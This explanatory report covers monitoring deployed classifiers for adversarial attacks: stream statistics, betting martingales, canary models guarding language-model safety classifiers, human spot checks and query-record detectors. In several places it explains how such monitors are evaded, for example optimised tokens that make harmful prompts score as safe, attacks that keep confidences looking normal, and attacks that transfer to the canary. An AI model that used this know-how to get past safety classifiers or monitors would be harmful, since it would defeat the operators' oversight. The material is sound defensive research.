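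These are good reasons to use a detector, but they don't justify testing it only against attackers who are unaware of it. Carlini and colleagues accept tests that limit the attacker's access, as long as the limits are realistic and clearly stated, but not tests that assume the method itself will stay secret. Rando and colleagues warn that complex, partly secret defences may protect users while preventing outsiders from measuring how well they work.

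### What a credible test reports

A credible report first states the attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed changes, then gives results for attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did this, and also checked that every adversarial example stayed within the allowed changes. They reported that between 96.4% and almost 100% of attacks fooled the classifier, which readers need to know to tell a good detector from a weak attack.

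Their test, however, included only attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label, whereas Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing attacks that accept any wrong label. Feature squeezing missed those attacks most often on colour photographs, so the verifier might miss more of them too.

The results should include clean accuracy and the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, preferably with the whole ROC curve, because an AUROC alone isn't enough to apply Tramèr's check. Tramèr asks researchers to directly report robust accuracy with detection, which would make detectors easy to compare with robust classifiers.

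Several simple checks can reveal a weak attack:

- A larger budget should never make the attack less successful, and a large enough one should defeat any system.
- Many small steps should work better than one large step.
- Doubling the number of steps shouldn't make much difference. If it does, the attack stopped too soon.
- Attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't, unless the gradients are misleading.

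Researchers should also combine the attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. Suppose two attacks each get past a detector on half the images. If they succeed on different halves, an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can pass every item on their checklist and still fail. They therefore ask researchers to release the code and trained model so that others can attack the defence themselves. Some of the team had once tested a group of published defences, and spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

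## Can a stream of outputs reveal what a single output hides?

A stream of outputs can reveal attacks if they are frequent enough and change the usual mix of labels or confidences. Output monitoring continuously checks for such changes, such as a spam filter that normally flags 5% of messages now flagging 4%. It doesn't need true labels or access to the network's activations, but it can't show which inputs were attacked or whether an attack caused the change.

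### Setting up a monitor

Output monitoring has four steps:

1. Choose a reference period in which the classifier worked normally.
2. Record the label and confidence of every output.
3. Compare each new window of outputs, such as the last hour or the last 10,000, with the reference.
4. Raise an alert if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

If attacks were already under way during the reference period, the monitor treats them as normal. The same problem can develop later if the operator keeps adding new outputs to the reference. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) points out that outputs produced after a change then enter the reference and make later ones look less unusual. A fixed reference avoids this but slowly goes out of date.

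### Comparing labels and confidences

The chi-squared test compares label frequencies. If the reference period leads the operator to expect $E_i$ outputs with label $i$, and the new window contains $O_i$, the test computes

$$X^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Suppose a mail filter normally labels 80% of messages harmless, 15% spam and 5% phishing, and a new window contains 1,000 messages.

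| Label | Expected | Observed | Contribution to $X^2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 800 | 815 | 0.28 |
| Spam | 150 | 153 | 0.06 |
| Phishing | 50 | 32 | 6.48 |

The total is 6.82. With three labels, chance alone produces a value at least this large in 3.3% of windows. An operator who accepts false alarms in 0.1% of windows would set the alert threshold at 13.8, so this window would not trigger an alert, even though phishing detections fell by more than a third.

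The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the reference and the new window in the share of outputs below any given confidence level. Suppose the largest gap is at a confidence of 0.7, with 12% of reference outputs below it and 5% of new ones, a difference of 0.07. With a very large reference and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the alert level is about $1.95/\sqrt{n}$ for a window of $n$ outputs. A gap of 0.07 therefore triggers an alert in a window of 1,000 outputs, where the alert level is 0.062, but not in a window of 500, where it is 0.087.

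In this example, the new outputs are suspicious because too few of them are uncertain. The confidence checks described earlier flag only low confidence, so they would miss this.

The attack share limits what the test can detect. If a share $q$ of the window is adversarial and the ordinary outputs haven't changed, the true gap can't exceed $q$, however strange the attacked outputs look. For a gap of $q$ to reach the alert level, the window needs roughly 38,000 outputs when $q$ is 1% and 3.8 million when it is 0.1%. If no ordinary output resembled the attacked ones, a detector that judges one input at a time would find the attacks much sooner.

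### How many outputs does it take?

Consider a filter that normally flags 5% of traffic. The operator accepts a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per window and wants a 90% chance of detecting a fall to a new share $p_1$. With $p_0 = 0.05$, the required number of outputs is about

$$n = \left(\frac{3.09\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

The constants 3.09 and 1.28 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 0.1% false-alarm rate and the 90% detection rate. Detecting a fall to 4% takes a window of about 8,500 outputs. A window of that size normally contains about 425 flagged items, with a standard deviation of about 20, and the operator raises an alert if the count is below 363. After the fall, the expected count is 340, and the operator raises an alert about nine times in ten.

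The next table assumes that attackers disguise items the filter would otherwise flag. The last column shows how many disguised items pass while the operator collects the window.

| Flagged share falls to | Outputs needed | Attacks that pass meanwhile |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 8,500 | 85 |
| 4.5% | 35,000 | 180 |
| 4.9% | 900,000 | 900 |
| 4.99% | 91 million | 9,100 |

When attacks are ten times rarer, detecting them takes about a hundred times as many outputs, so about ten times as many attacks succeed before detection. Monitoring can therefore limit how fast an attacker works, but a patient attacker may do more total damage before the alert than a hasty one.

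Attacks are harder to detect if they are added to the usual traffic instead of replacing part of it. The filter then flags as many items as before, and the flagged share falls only because the total has grown. If attacks make up 1% of the total, the flagged share falls from 5% to 4.95%, which takes about 3.6 million outputs to detect. For the flagged share to fall to 4%, attacks would have to make up 20% of the total.

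The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. If every message arrives in a batch of 20 identical copies, 8,500 outputs contain only 425 independent decisions. The number of flagged items then typically varies by about 90 instead of 20, and roughly a quarter of ordinary windows fall below the alert level of 363. An operator should therefore measure how much the number of flagged items varies between ordinary windows before setting an alert level.

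### Adding up small deviations

A window test ignores everything before the current window, so a small but lasting change can go undetected for months. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward:

$$W_t = \max\{0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k\}$$

Here $Z_t$ measures how far the newest observation deviates in the suspicious direction, and $k$ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later change. The operator raises an alert when $W_t$ reaches a chosen level $h$. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to the words within a single language-model prompt, where a lasting rise in unpredictability can reveal an adversarial ending.

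Suppose the filter handles 10,000 items a day and normally flags 500, with a typical variation of 22. Let $Z_t$ be the day's shortfall divided by 22, and let $k$ be 0.23. If the filter flags 478 items on the first day, the sum is 0.77. Flagging 511 on the second day lowers it to 0.04, and flagging 456 on the third raises it to 1.81.

If the flagged share falls to 4.9%, the average shortfall is only ten items a day. With $h$ set at about 9, the cumulative sum raises one false alarm every 1,000 days on average and detects the fall after about five weeks. Testing each day's count separately, with the same false-alarm rate, takes about eight months to detect it.

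### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Repeated testing makes false alarms almost inevitable. If each window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 1,000 windows is 63%. A cumulative sum also raises a false alarm eventually, although the operator can make the average time before one very long.

A test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets, output by output, that the stream has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth never grows, so lasting growth is evidence of a change.

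For the filter, a gambler who expects the flagged share to fall to 4% can multiply the wealth by 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 for each flagged item and by 0.96/0.95 ≈ 1.0105 for each of the others. If the true share is still 5%, the average factor is

$$0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.96}{0.95} = 1$$

Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that if every bet is fair, then for wealth $M_t$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

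$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

With an alarm level of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 0.1%, however long the monitor runs. To see why, suppose the gambler had a 0.2% chance of reaching 1,000 and always stopped there. The gambler's average wealth would then be at least 0.2% of 1,000, or two units, but fair bets can't turn one unit into two on average.

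If the share falls to 4% just as the monitor starts, the wealth reaches 1,000 after about 6,100 outputs on average. Detecting a fall to 4.9% takes about 650,000 outputs, with bets suited to that change. Both figures are lower than those for the window test, but they assume the gambler guessed the new share correctly.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a monitor for rises in the rate of unsafe events that avoids having to guess the new rate by dividing the initial stake equally among many possible rates. Its false-alarm guarantee holds even if events aren't independent, as long as the chance of the next event, given everything so far, never exceeds the reference rate. Batches of identical messages would break that condition.

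### Changes that come late

A gambler who bets from the first day loses money while nothing is wrong. In the filter example, the gambler typically has about six millionths of a unit left after 10,000 ordinary outputs. If the flagged share then falls to 4%, the gambler needs nearly 17,000 more outputs to reach 1,000 units, instead of the 6,100 needed when starting from one unit.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address this by dividing the initial stake among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. A gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing before it. The detection delay still grows with the length of the quiet period, but only logarithmically. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with this kind of lifetime guarantee can avoid such growth entirely.

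A test applied the new method to the entropy of an ImageNet classifier's outputs. The first 8,000 photographs were clean, and all later ones had heavy artificial damage, such as noise or blur. With 1,000 reference images and a 5% limit on false alarms, the new method's median delay in detecting the damage was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method.

Kuang and Xia ranked each new output's entropy among those of the reference outputs and bet on the next rank. In a similar test with CIFAR-10 photographs, their method detected 80% of the changes within 28 images, using only 20 reference images.

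These delays are much shorter than in the filter example because every image after the change was damaged. The tests included no adversarial examples and didn't mix a few bad inputs with many ordinary ones, so they don't show how quickly either method would detect an attack.

Kuang and Xia also identify changes that a betting method can miss. If some outputs become unusually uncertain and equally many become unusually confident, the average rank stays the same. In simulations of such symmetric changes, methods that bet on the average rank detected almost none within 1,000 observations, while a method that bet on the rank's distance from the middle detected nearly all of them. Attacks could produce this pattern, since some make the classifier's outputs uncertain and others make them overconfident. Betting on both quantities covers symmetric changes as well as shifts in the average rank, but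 slows detection slightly.

The size of the reference also limits detection, however long the monitor runs. For bell-shaped scores that move by $\mu$ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia prove that no monitor whose false-alarm guarantee holds for every possible distribution can detect the change with a probability above

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)$$

$n$ is the number of reference outputs, and $\Phi$ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. For a change of a tenth of a standard deviation and a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the ceiling is 1.8% with 100 reference outputs, 53% with 1,000 and 92% with 2,000. More live traffic can't make up for having few reference outputs, because it adds no information about what was normal before.

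Some methods give up a guaranteed false-alarm rate so that they can adapt to recent data. One such method, from *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), compares the two halves of a moving window and keeps adjusting its alert level. The paper reports at least 48% fewer false alarms on average than common alternatives. The method may still miss a change that builds up slowly, because the two halves of the window may differ too little.

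### Tests with adversarial examples

In *Failing Loudly*, the study quoted earlier on how machine learning systems fail silently, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton checked whether statistical tests could tell a set of test images containing adversarial examples from ordinary images. They made the adversarial examples by altering 10%, 50% or 100% of the set with the fast gradient sign method. They also tried other changes, such as adding noise, rotating images and removing images from one class.

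The best method overall applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the probability of each label. Ten labels required ten tests, so each test used a threshold of 0.5% to keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The table gives the percentage of changes this method detected on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Outputs in the window | Adversarial examples, all shares | All changes, 10% of images altered | All changes, 50% | All changes, 100% |
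|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 26 |
| 100 | 43 | 25 | 53 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 54 | 72 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 66 | 85 | 86 |

The method detected most adversarial sets once it had 1,000 outputs. But the figures in the 1,000-output column are averages over the three attack shares, and even the smallest, 10%, is high for a deployed system. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single unusual inputs may work better for smaller shares. The fast gradient sign method also isn't designed to keep the mix of outputs normal, and the researchers say they don't offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

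Across all kinds of change, tests on the full probabilities detected 70% of changes with 1,000 outputs, compared with 46% for a chi-squared test on the predicted labels alone. An operator who stores only the final label therefore loses much of the information that helps detect a change.

### Adversarial campaigns

In *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) argue that defenders should look for campaigns of adversarial inputs, because a single one is "statistically invisible". They propose tracking the distribution of a classifier's scores separately for each true class. This requires labels, which in computer security may arrive within a second or after several days.

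They also consider an alarm that needs no labels. It counts how many scores fall close to the boundary between the two classes. Their two experiments suggest opposite conclusions. In the first, they used the Carlini-Wagner attack against a classifier that separated handwritten 1s from other digits. The attacked images clustered near the boundary, so a large number of them would have triggered the alarm.

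The second experiment used a malware detector that read the raw bytes of files. The researchers had deliberately kept it weak, and it misclassified 855 of 4,000 ordinary files. They then added 1,036 altered files, all of which it misclassified with confidence above 0.97. The altered files made up a fifth of the total and raised the error rate from 21% to 38%. Because none of their scores were near the decision boundary, an alarm that counted uncertain scores would have missed all of them.

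Echauz and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack must preserve. An altered image has to look like the original, which usually leaves it close to the boundary, whereas an altered malware file can change much more because it only has to keep working. The alarm's design is also part of the reason, since a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on all the scores might have shown too many extreme ones, provided the operator knew the usual distribution.

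Knowing that a campaign is under way can change how an operator should treat suspicious inputs. Echauz and colleagues show this with an idealised classifier that is right 93% of the time. If the operator reverses the classifier's answer whenever a score lies near the boundary, accuracy in ordinary traffic falls to 79%, because most uncertain answers are still right. During a campaign in which half the inputs mislead the classifier, reversing some answers improves accuracy, but choosing which ones to reverse requires true labels from the campaign.

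### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator cares more about a fall in accuracy than about a change in the outputs. The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is the classifier's average confidence. An average of 0.9 means about 90% accuracy only if confidence matches how often the classifier is right.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced, is usually better. It starts from labelled test inputs and finds the threshold $t$ at which

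$$\text{share of test inputs with } s(x) < t \;=\; \text{error rate on test inputs}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the confidence, or another score that is higher when the classifier is more certain. The estimated live error rate is the share of live inputs that score below the same threshold. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 80 of those test images have a confidence below 0.62. If 150 of the next 1,000 live images fall below 0.62, the estimated live accuracy is 85%.

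Garg and colleagues compared such estimates with the true accuracy on many kinds of changed data. The table gives the average error of each estimate, in percentage points.

| Test images | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs and other natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 4.9 |
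| Objects of kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The method is useful for natural changes of familiar kinds, but the last row shows that it can be badly wrong. Garg and colleagues prove that no method of this type works for every change, because the same live inputs could have different true labels, and nobody can tell which case applies without seeing any labels. Every estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) gives the same warning for radar, where the link between confidence and error can change with the surroundings.

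Thresholded confidence is reliable only if more outputs fall below the threshold when more answers are wrong. Attacks that produce confident errors violate this condition. Suppose the classifier above receives 900 ordinary images, which it labels with its usual 92% accuracy, and 100 adversarial ones, which it mislabels with a confidence above 0.62. The true accuracy falls to 82.8%, but only 72 of the 1,000 outputs are below the threshold, so the estimate rises to 92.8%, and it would rise further if more of the images were adversarial ones of this kind.

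The detector tests described earlier included such attacks. An operator could treat unusually low uncertainty as suspicious, but *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) notes that an attacker could then keep the uncertainty close to its original value. Fewer attacks succeed on adversarially trained networks, but the successful ones still generally receive high confidence, as *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) found.

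Label-free monitoring can also fail when nobody is attacking. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs until the classifier's error exceeded a safe limit at step 600. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test, while one that received one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step raised an alarm at about step 760.

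### Errors that leave the stream unchanged

Some attacks don't change label frequencies. If an attacker makes a classifier label 100 pandas as gibbons and 100 gibbons as pandas, the totals stay the same, so the chi-squared test can't detect the attack. The confidences may still change, which is one reason to monitor them as well as label frequencies.

If the attacked outputs also match the usual mix of confidences, the stream is statistically identical to an ordinary one, so no test on the recorded labels and confidences can do better than chance, however many outputs the operator collects. To produce such a stream, an attacker would need to know the usual mix and control the classifier's final confidence on each input, which is harder than causing errors. Someone with a copy of the model and a sample of typical inputs might manage it, but an outsider who sees only labels would find it harder.

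### Natural changes that look like attacks

A real change in the stream often has a harmless cause. Customers send different messages at weekends, a hospital replaces a scanner, or a spammer stops sending. In the filter example, suppose the share of messages that are spam falls, so that the filter flags 4.4% of messages instead of 5%. The gambler who bets on 4% then reaches the alarm level of 1,000 after about 36,000 outputs, although nobody is attacking. Ville's inequality limits only the alarms that arise by chance in an unchanged stream.

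Rabanser and colleagues unexpectedly detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The 6s in the training set were rotated slightly to the right, which did not noticeably reduce accuracy. With another dataset, they trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and evaluated it on the same objects photographed from the other. Their tests detected this change too, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

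Larger windows make this problem worse. With ten million outputs, the filter's operator has a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4.97%, which ordinary changes in traffic could easily cause. The operator needs windows this large to find rare attacks, but will then also detect many harmless changes of the same size.

Natural changes can also cause confident errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that a classifier favours labels that were common in training, so it may be confidently wrong when label frequencies change in deployment. A changed label mix or a rise in confidence can therefore have causes other than an attack. To find the cause, an operator needs information from outside the stream, such as true labels for some of the inputs or a second model's answers.

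## What do a second model, checked samples and query records add?

A second model, checked samples and query records can reveal attacks that the classifier's own outputs hide, but each misses some. In one experiment, one second model flagged 76% of successful attacks and another flagged 94%. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a person who checks 3,000 random inputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. Records of past queries have exposed some attacks within six queries, but they can't reveal attacks that need no queries.

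### Comparing two safety classifiers

A canary model is a second classifier that receives every input the deployed one does. The operator treats disagreement between the two as a warning. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) proposed pairing two classifiers of similar accuracy but different structure, because an attack built around one model's structure should affect the other differently.

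In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested canaries on classifiers that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. The deployed classifier was DeBERTa, a network with 86 million parameters that scores each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and blocks it at 0.5 or above. One canary, Text-Moderation, had the same design and size but different earlier training. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, were about 100 times larger.

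The attack used DeBERTa's gradients to choose 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to add to a harmful prompt. In 49 of 100 attempts, DeBERTa scored the altered prompt below 0.5 and would have let it through. Two of those 49 prompts had scored below 0.5 before the attack.

In a separate experiment, Leong ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a stream of DeBERTa's own scores that included 22 successful attacks. The test missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacked prompts scored about 0.01, like ordinary safe prompts. The same test on Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in 14 of the 40 runs.

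The canary alarm compares the two models' scores for the same prompt:

$$d(x) = |f_{\text{canary}}(x) - f_{\text{deployed}}(x)|$$

Leong measured the difference between the DeBERTa and canary scores on clean inputs and set the alarm level at the 95th percentile, so about 5% of clean inputs would trigger an alert. If 95% of clean prompts had a difference of at most 0.3, for example, the alarm level would be 0.3. A prompt that DeBERTa scores 0.01 and the canary scores 0.90 would then trigger an alert, because the scores differ by 0.89.

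| Canary | Attacks flagged, of 49 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 37 | 75.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 46 | 93.9% |
| Text-Moderation and Llama Guard | 48 | 98.0% |
| All three | 48 | 98.0% |

With several canaries, an alert from any one of them counted, which also adds false alerts. If each canary independently flags 5% of inputs by mistake, two together flag 9.75% and three flag 14.3%. Leong didn't raise the alarm levels to compensate, so the last two rows are too favourable for an operator with a fixed limit on false alerts.

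Leong replaced the optimised tokens with 20 random ones to test whether gibberish alone would trigger the canary. Disagreement between Llama Guard and DeBERTa then triggered alerts on 12.2% of prompts, compared with 75.5% for the optimised tokens. Pairs of models that didn't include DeBERTa showed no significant difference between optimised and random tokens. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the attack's effect on the model it was designed for.

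Contrary to the 2018 proposal, the canary most like DeBERTa worked best, but four models are too few to show whether a different design helps. All 49 prompts also came from one kind of attack on one classifier. The measured rate was 75.5%, but even for similar prompts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 85%.

### Why transfer limits a canary

A canary can't help detect an attack that fools it in the same way as the main classifier. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, an attack designed for one linear classifier also fooled a second, even though a fifth of the second classifier's weights had the opposite sign. Both output "dog", so comparing their labels would not have revealed the attack.

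The attack lowered the first classifier's score by 4.8. If a share $f$ of the second classifier's weights have the opposite sign to the first's, the attack lowers the second's score by $4.8(1-2f)$. The second classifier's score starts at +2, so its answer stays right only if $f$ is above about 29%. More generally, if a share $t$ of successful attacks gives both classifiers the same wrong label, comparing their labels can catch at most a share $1-t$ of those attacks.

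Related models tend to share weaknesses. *STROKE* (2026) tested attacks that cover small parts of an image and found moderate transfer between related convolutional networks, and less between those networks and transformers. A very different canary model may resist transfer better, but if it also disagrees with the main classifier more often on ordinary inputs, the operator has to raise the alarm level.

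Attacks rarely transferred between models in Leong's tests. None of 50 added texts that had fooled DeBERTa changed Llama Guard's answer from unsafe to safe. Llama Guard still missed 12 of the 49 attacks in the main test, perhaps because it had already scored some of those prompts as safe.

Another of Leong's experiments supports that explanation. It tested ten attacked prompts on four canaries, which were versions of a larger DeBERTa from different stages of training. In 14 of the 40 combinations, the canary scored the attacked prompt as safe, but in 12 of those it had also scored the original prompt as safe. So a canary's ordinary mistakes can cause more misses than transfer does.

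Attackers who know the canary do better. With full access to two versions of the same network, an attack got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts, including 6 of the 13 that both models had originally scored as unsafe. An attack that also tried to keep the two scores close together failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of models, but on only 3 of 10 with another.

When there are only two labels, two fooled models must agree, but models with more detailed outputs can be wrong in different ways. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared pairs of vision models. Attacks transferred easily between similar models, but the models reported different numbers, labels and sizes of objects. Every pair detected attacks with an AUROC above 0.85, and most exceeded 0.95. Pairs of models with different designs detected attacks less well, although attacks transferred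 less between them.

Natural changes in the data can also cause disagreement, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to detect such changes when they reduce accuracy. A rise in disagreement can therefore reveal a change but not whether an attacker caused it.

### Language models as canaries

Leong also asked general-purpose language models to rate the same 49 attacked prompts from 0 to 1. A prompt was flagged if the language model scored it at least 0.5 and DeBERTa scored it below 0.5. GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of the prompts (83.7%) and wrongly flagged seven of 1,000 harmless ones, and it cost about 3 cents per 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.1 flagged 46 (93.9%) and wrongly flagged six, at about nine times the cost. Both are older models, and Leong withdrew the results for some newer ones because of an error in the test program.

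Adding the attack text hardly changed most language models' scores, which suggests that the scores reflected the underlying request. But in 59 of 980 combinations of prompt and model, it lowered the score from 0.5 or above to below 0.5. GPT-4o mini's detection rate also fell to 63.3% when the prompts were in Spanish.

In another test, the deployed model and the second model were both language models, and their disagreement flagged only one of 50 harmful prompts. Both models had usually recognised the harm, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, so there was little disagreement to detect. This failure is mostly harmless, because the deployed model would block a prompt it scores as unsafe. But it means an operator can't use disagreement as a general measure of harmful content.

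A canary can also fail silently. Reasoning models use part of their token limit on hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts, but with 500 tokens they returned one for at least 99. If the surrounding program treats an empty reply as "safe", the canary never raises an alert.

Testing the token limit on simple prompts may not show that it is too low for attacked ones. To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed about 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts but 117 for attacked ones. The attacked prompts were also longer and harmful, so the attack itself may not be why o3 needed more tokens.

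### How many inputs should a person check?

A person may not notice an adversarial change but can often tell that the classifier's label is wrong. A panda with a faint pattern added still looks like a panda, so anyone who sees the picture labelled "gibbon" can spot the error. An operator can therefore have people check the labels on a random sample of inputs.

If a share $q$ of inputs is adversarial, the chance that one random input is not adversarial is $1-q$. The chance that none of $n$ inputs is adversarial is $(1-q)^n$, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

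$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Attack share (q) | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 26% | 29,956 |

The last column is close to $3/q$. The same rule applies when reviewers find no attacks in a sample. If they check 3,000 inputs and find none, the operator can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of inputs, provided the reviewers would have recognised any attack. With a million inputs a day, there could still be up to 1,000 attacks a day.

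Reviewers can miss an attack even when it is in the sample they check. If 80% of attacks succeed and reviewers notice 90% of the resulting wrong labels, the share of checks that would reveal an attack falls from 0.1% to 0.072%, and 3,000 checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers do worse when the label is hard to judge. Few people can tell from a table of network measurements whether traffic is malicious, and the radiologists in the mammogram study missed many images whose medical content had changed.

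Ordinary mistakes make the attacks harder to find. If the classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs, 3,000 checks will find about 150 ordinary errors, give or take 12, and about three attacks. Three extra errors are too few to stand out from that variation, so reviewers have to examine the errors one by one and look for surprising ones, such as a clear photograph that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence.

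Random checks are more efficient when the operator knows which label an attacker wants. Suppose a classifier labels 2% of inputs "authorised" and every successful attack produces that label. If successful attacks are 0.1% of all inputs, they are 5% of those labelled "authorised". The operator can then check 59 random inputs with that label for a 95% chance of including at least one attack.

### Checking where the models disagree

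People can also focus their checks on inputs where the canary disagrees with the deployed classifier. Suppose a million inputs include 1,000 successful attacks, and the canary disagrees on 75% of those and on 5% of ordinary inputs. The models then disagree on 50,700 inputs, of which 750 are attacks. That is about 1.5%, or 15 times the share in all traffic. About 200 checks of these inputs would therefore give a 95% chance of including an attack, compared with about 3,000 checks of inputs drawn from all traffic.

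However, a sample drawn only from disagreements no longer represents the traffic. If reviewers check 400 disagreements and find six attacks, the 1.5% rate applies to disagreements, not to all queries. Applying it to all 50,700 disagreements gives an estimate of about 760 attacks, but this leaves out the 250 attacks on which the models agree. These include the attacks that transfer, which the canary can't reveal.

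The operator therefore needs a random sample of the agreements too. Suppose reviewers check 600 of the 949,300 agreements. They have only a 15% chance of including any of the 250 attacks among them. If they find none, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the attack share among the agreements, or about 4,700 attacks. Reviewers can find examples quickly by checking disagreements, but they need many random checks of the agreements to put a useful limit on the total.

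Sampling only low-confidence outputs has a similar bias. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that systems that automatically accept confident predictions also accept confident errors. Many adversarial examples produce such errors, so people need to check some confident outputs as well.

### Looking for near-identical queries

An attacker who can only query a model often has to try many slightly different versions of one input. The series looks unusual even though each query may look ordinary on its own. A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier queries and checks whether new ones resemble them too closely.

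Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early detector based on query records for CIFAR-10 photographs. A small network condensed each image into 256 numbers, giving similar-looking images similar numbers. For each new query, the detector found the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and raised an alert if their average distance from the new one fell below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order.

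They then ran two attacks that didn't try to avoid detection. One needed an average of 325,200 queries per success and triggered 6,377 alerts. The other needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. If the operator closes an account after each alert, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

Both attacks triggered about one alert per 51 queries. This is close to the design's maximum, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears the account's record after each alert. But the detector flagged only about 2% of the attack's queries, so an attacker with enough accounts could continue. At that rate, an attack that needs only 1,000 queries would trigger about 20 alerts.

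Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared queries across all accounts and rejected each suspicious one. Storing and comparing whole images would be too slow, since comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight therefore stores a compact fingerprint of each image, which it makes in four steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values, which removes many tiny changes.
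2. It puts the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. It converts each run into a hash, a code that is always the same for the same run and that nobody can practically convert back.
4. It sorts the hashes by numerical value and keeps the top 50.

If one value in the image still differs after rounding, at most 20 of the 3,053 runs change, so on average fewer than one of the 50 stored hashes changes. Unrelated images share almost no hashes. Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

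In tests with five kinds of attack, Blacklight usually detected the attack within two to six queries, though one kind took up to about 40 on average. When the flagged queries were rejected, no attack succeeded within the limit of 100,000 queries. Against the older detector, attackers who kept going after each alert still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

These results are from 2020. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) notes that adaptive attackers have since broken several defences. The paper's detector looks for patterns in how an attacker's queries change from one to the next, instead of comparing the inputs themselves.

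### When ordinary queries look alike

Honest users also send similar images. A security camera may film the same empty car park all day, and a detector that relies only on similarity can flag its pictures as an attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

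*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check to reduce these false alarms. Once the detector has collected at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the classifier's probabilities for one label are correlated over time. An attack tends to produce this correlation because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Lee and colleagues don't expect it in ordinary camera pictures.

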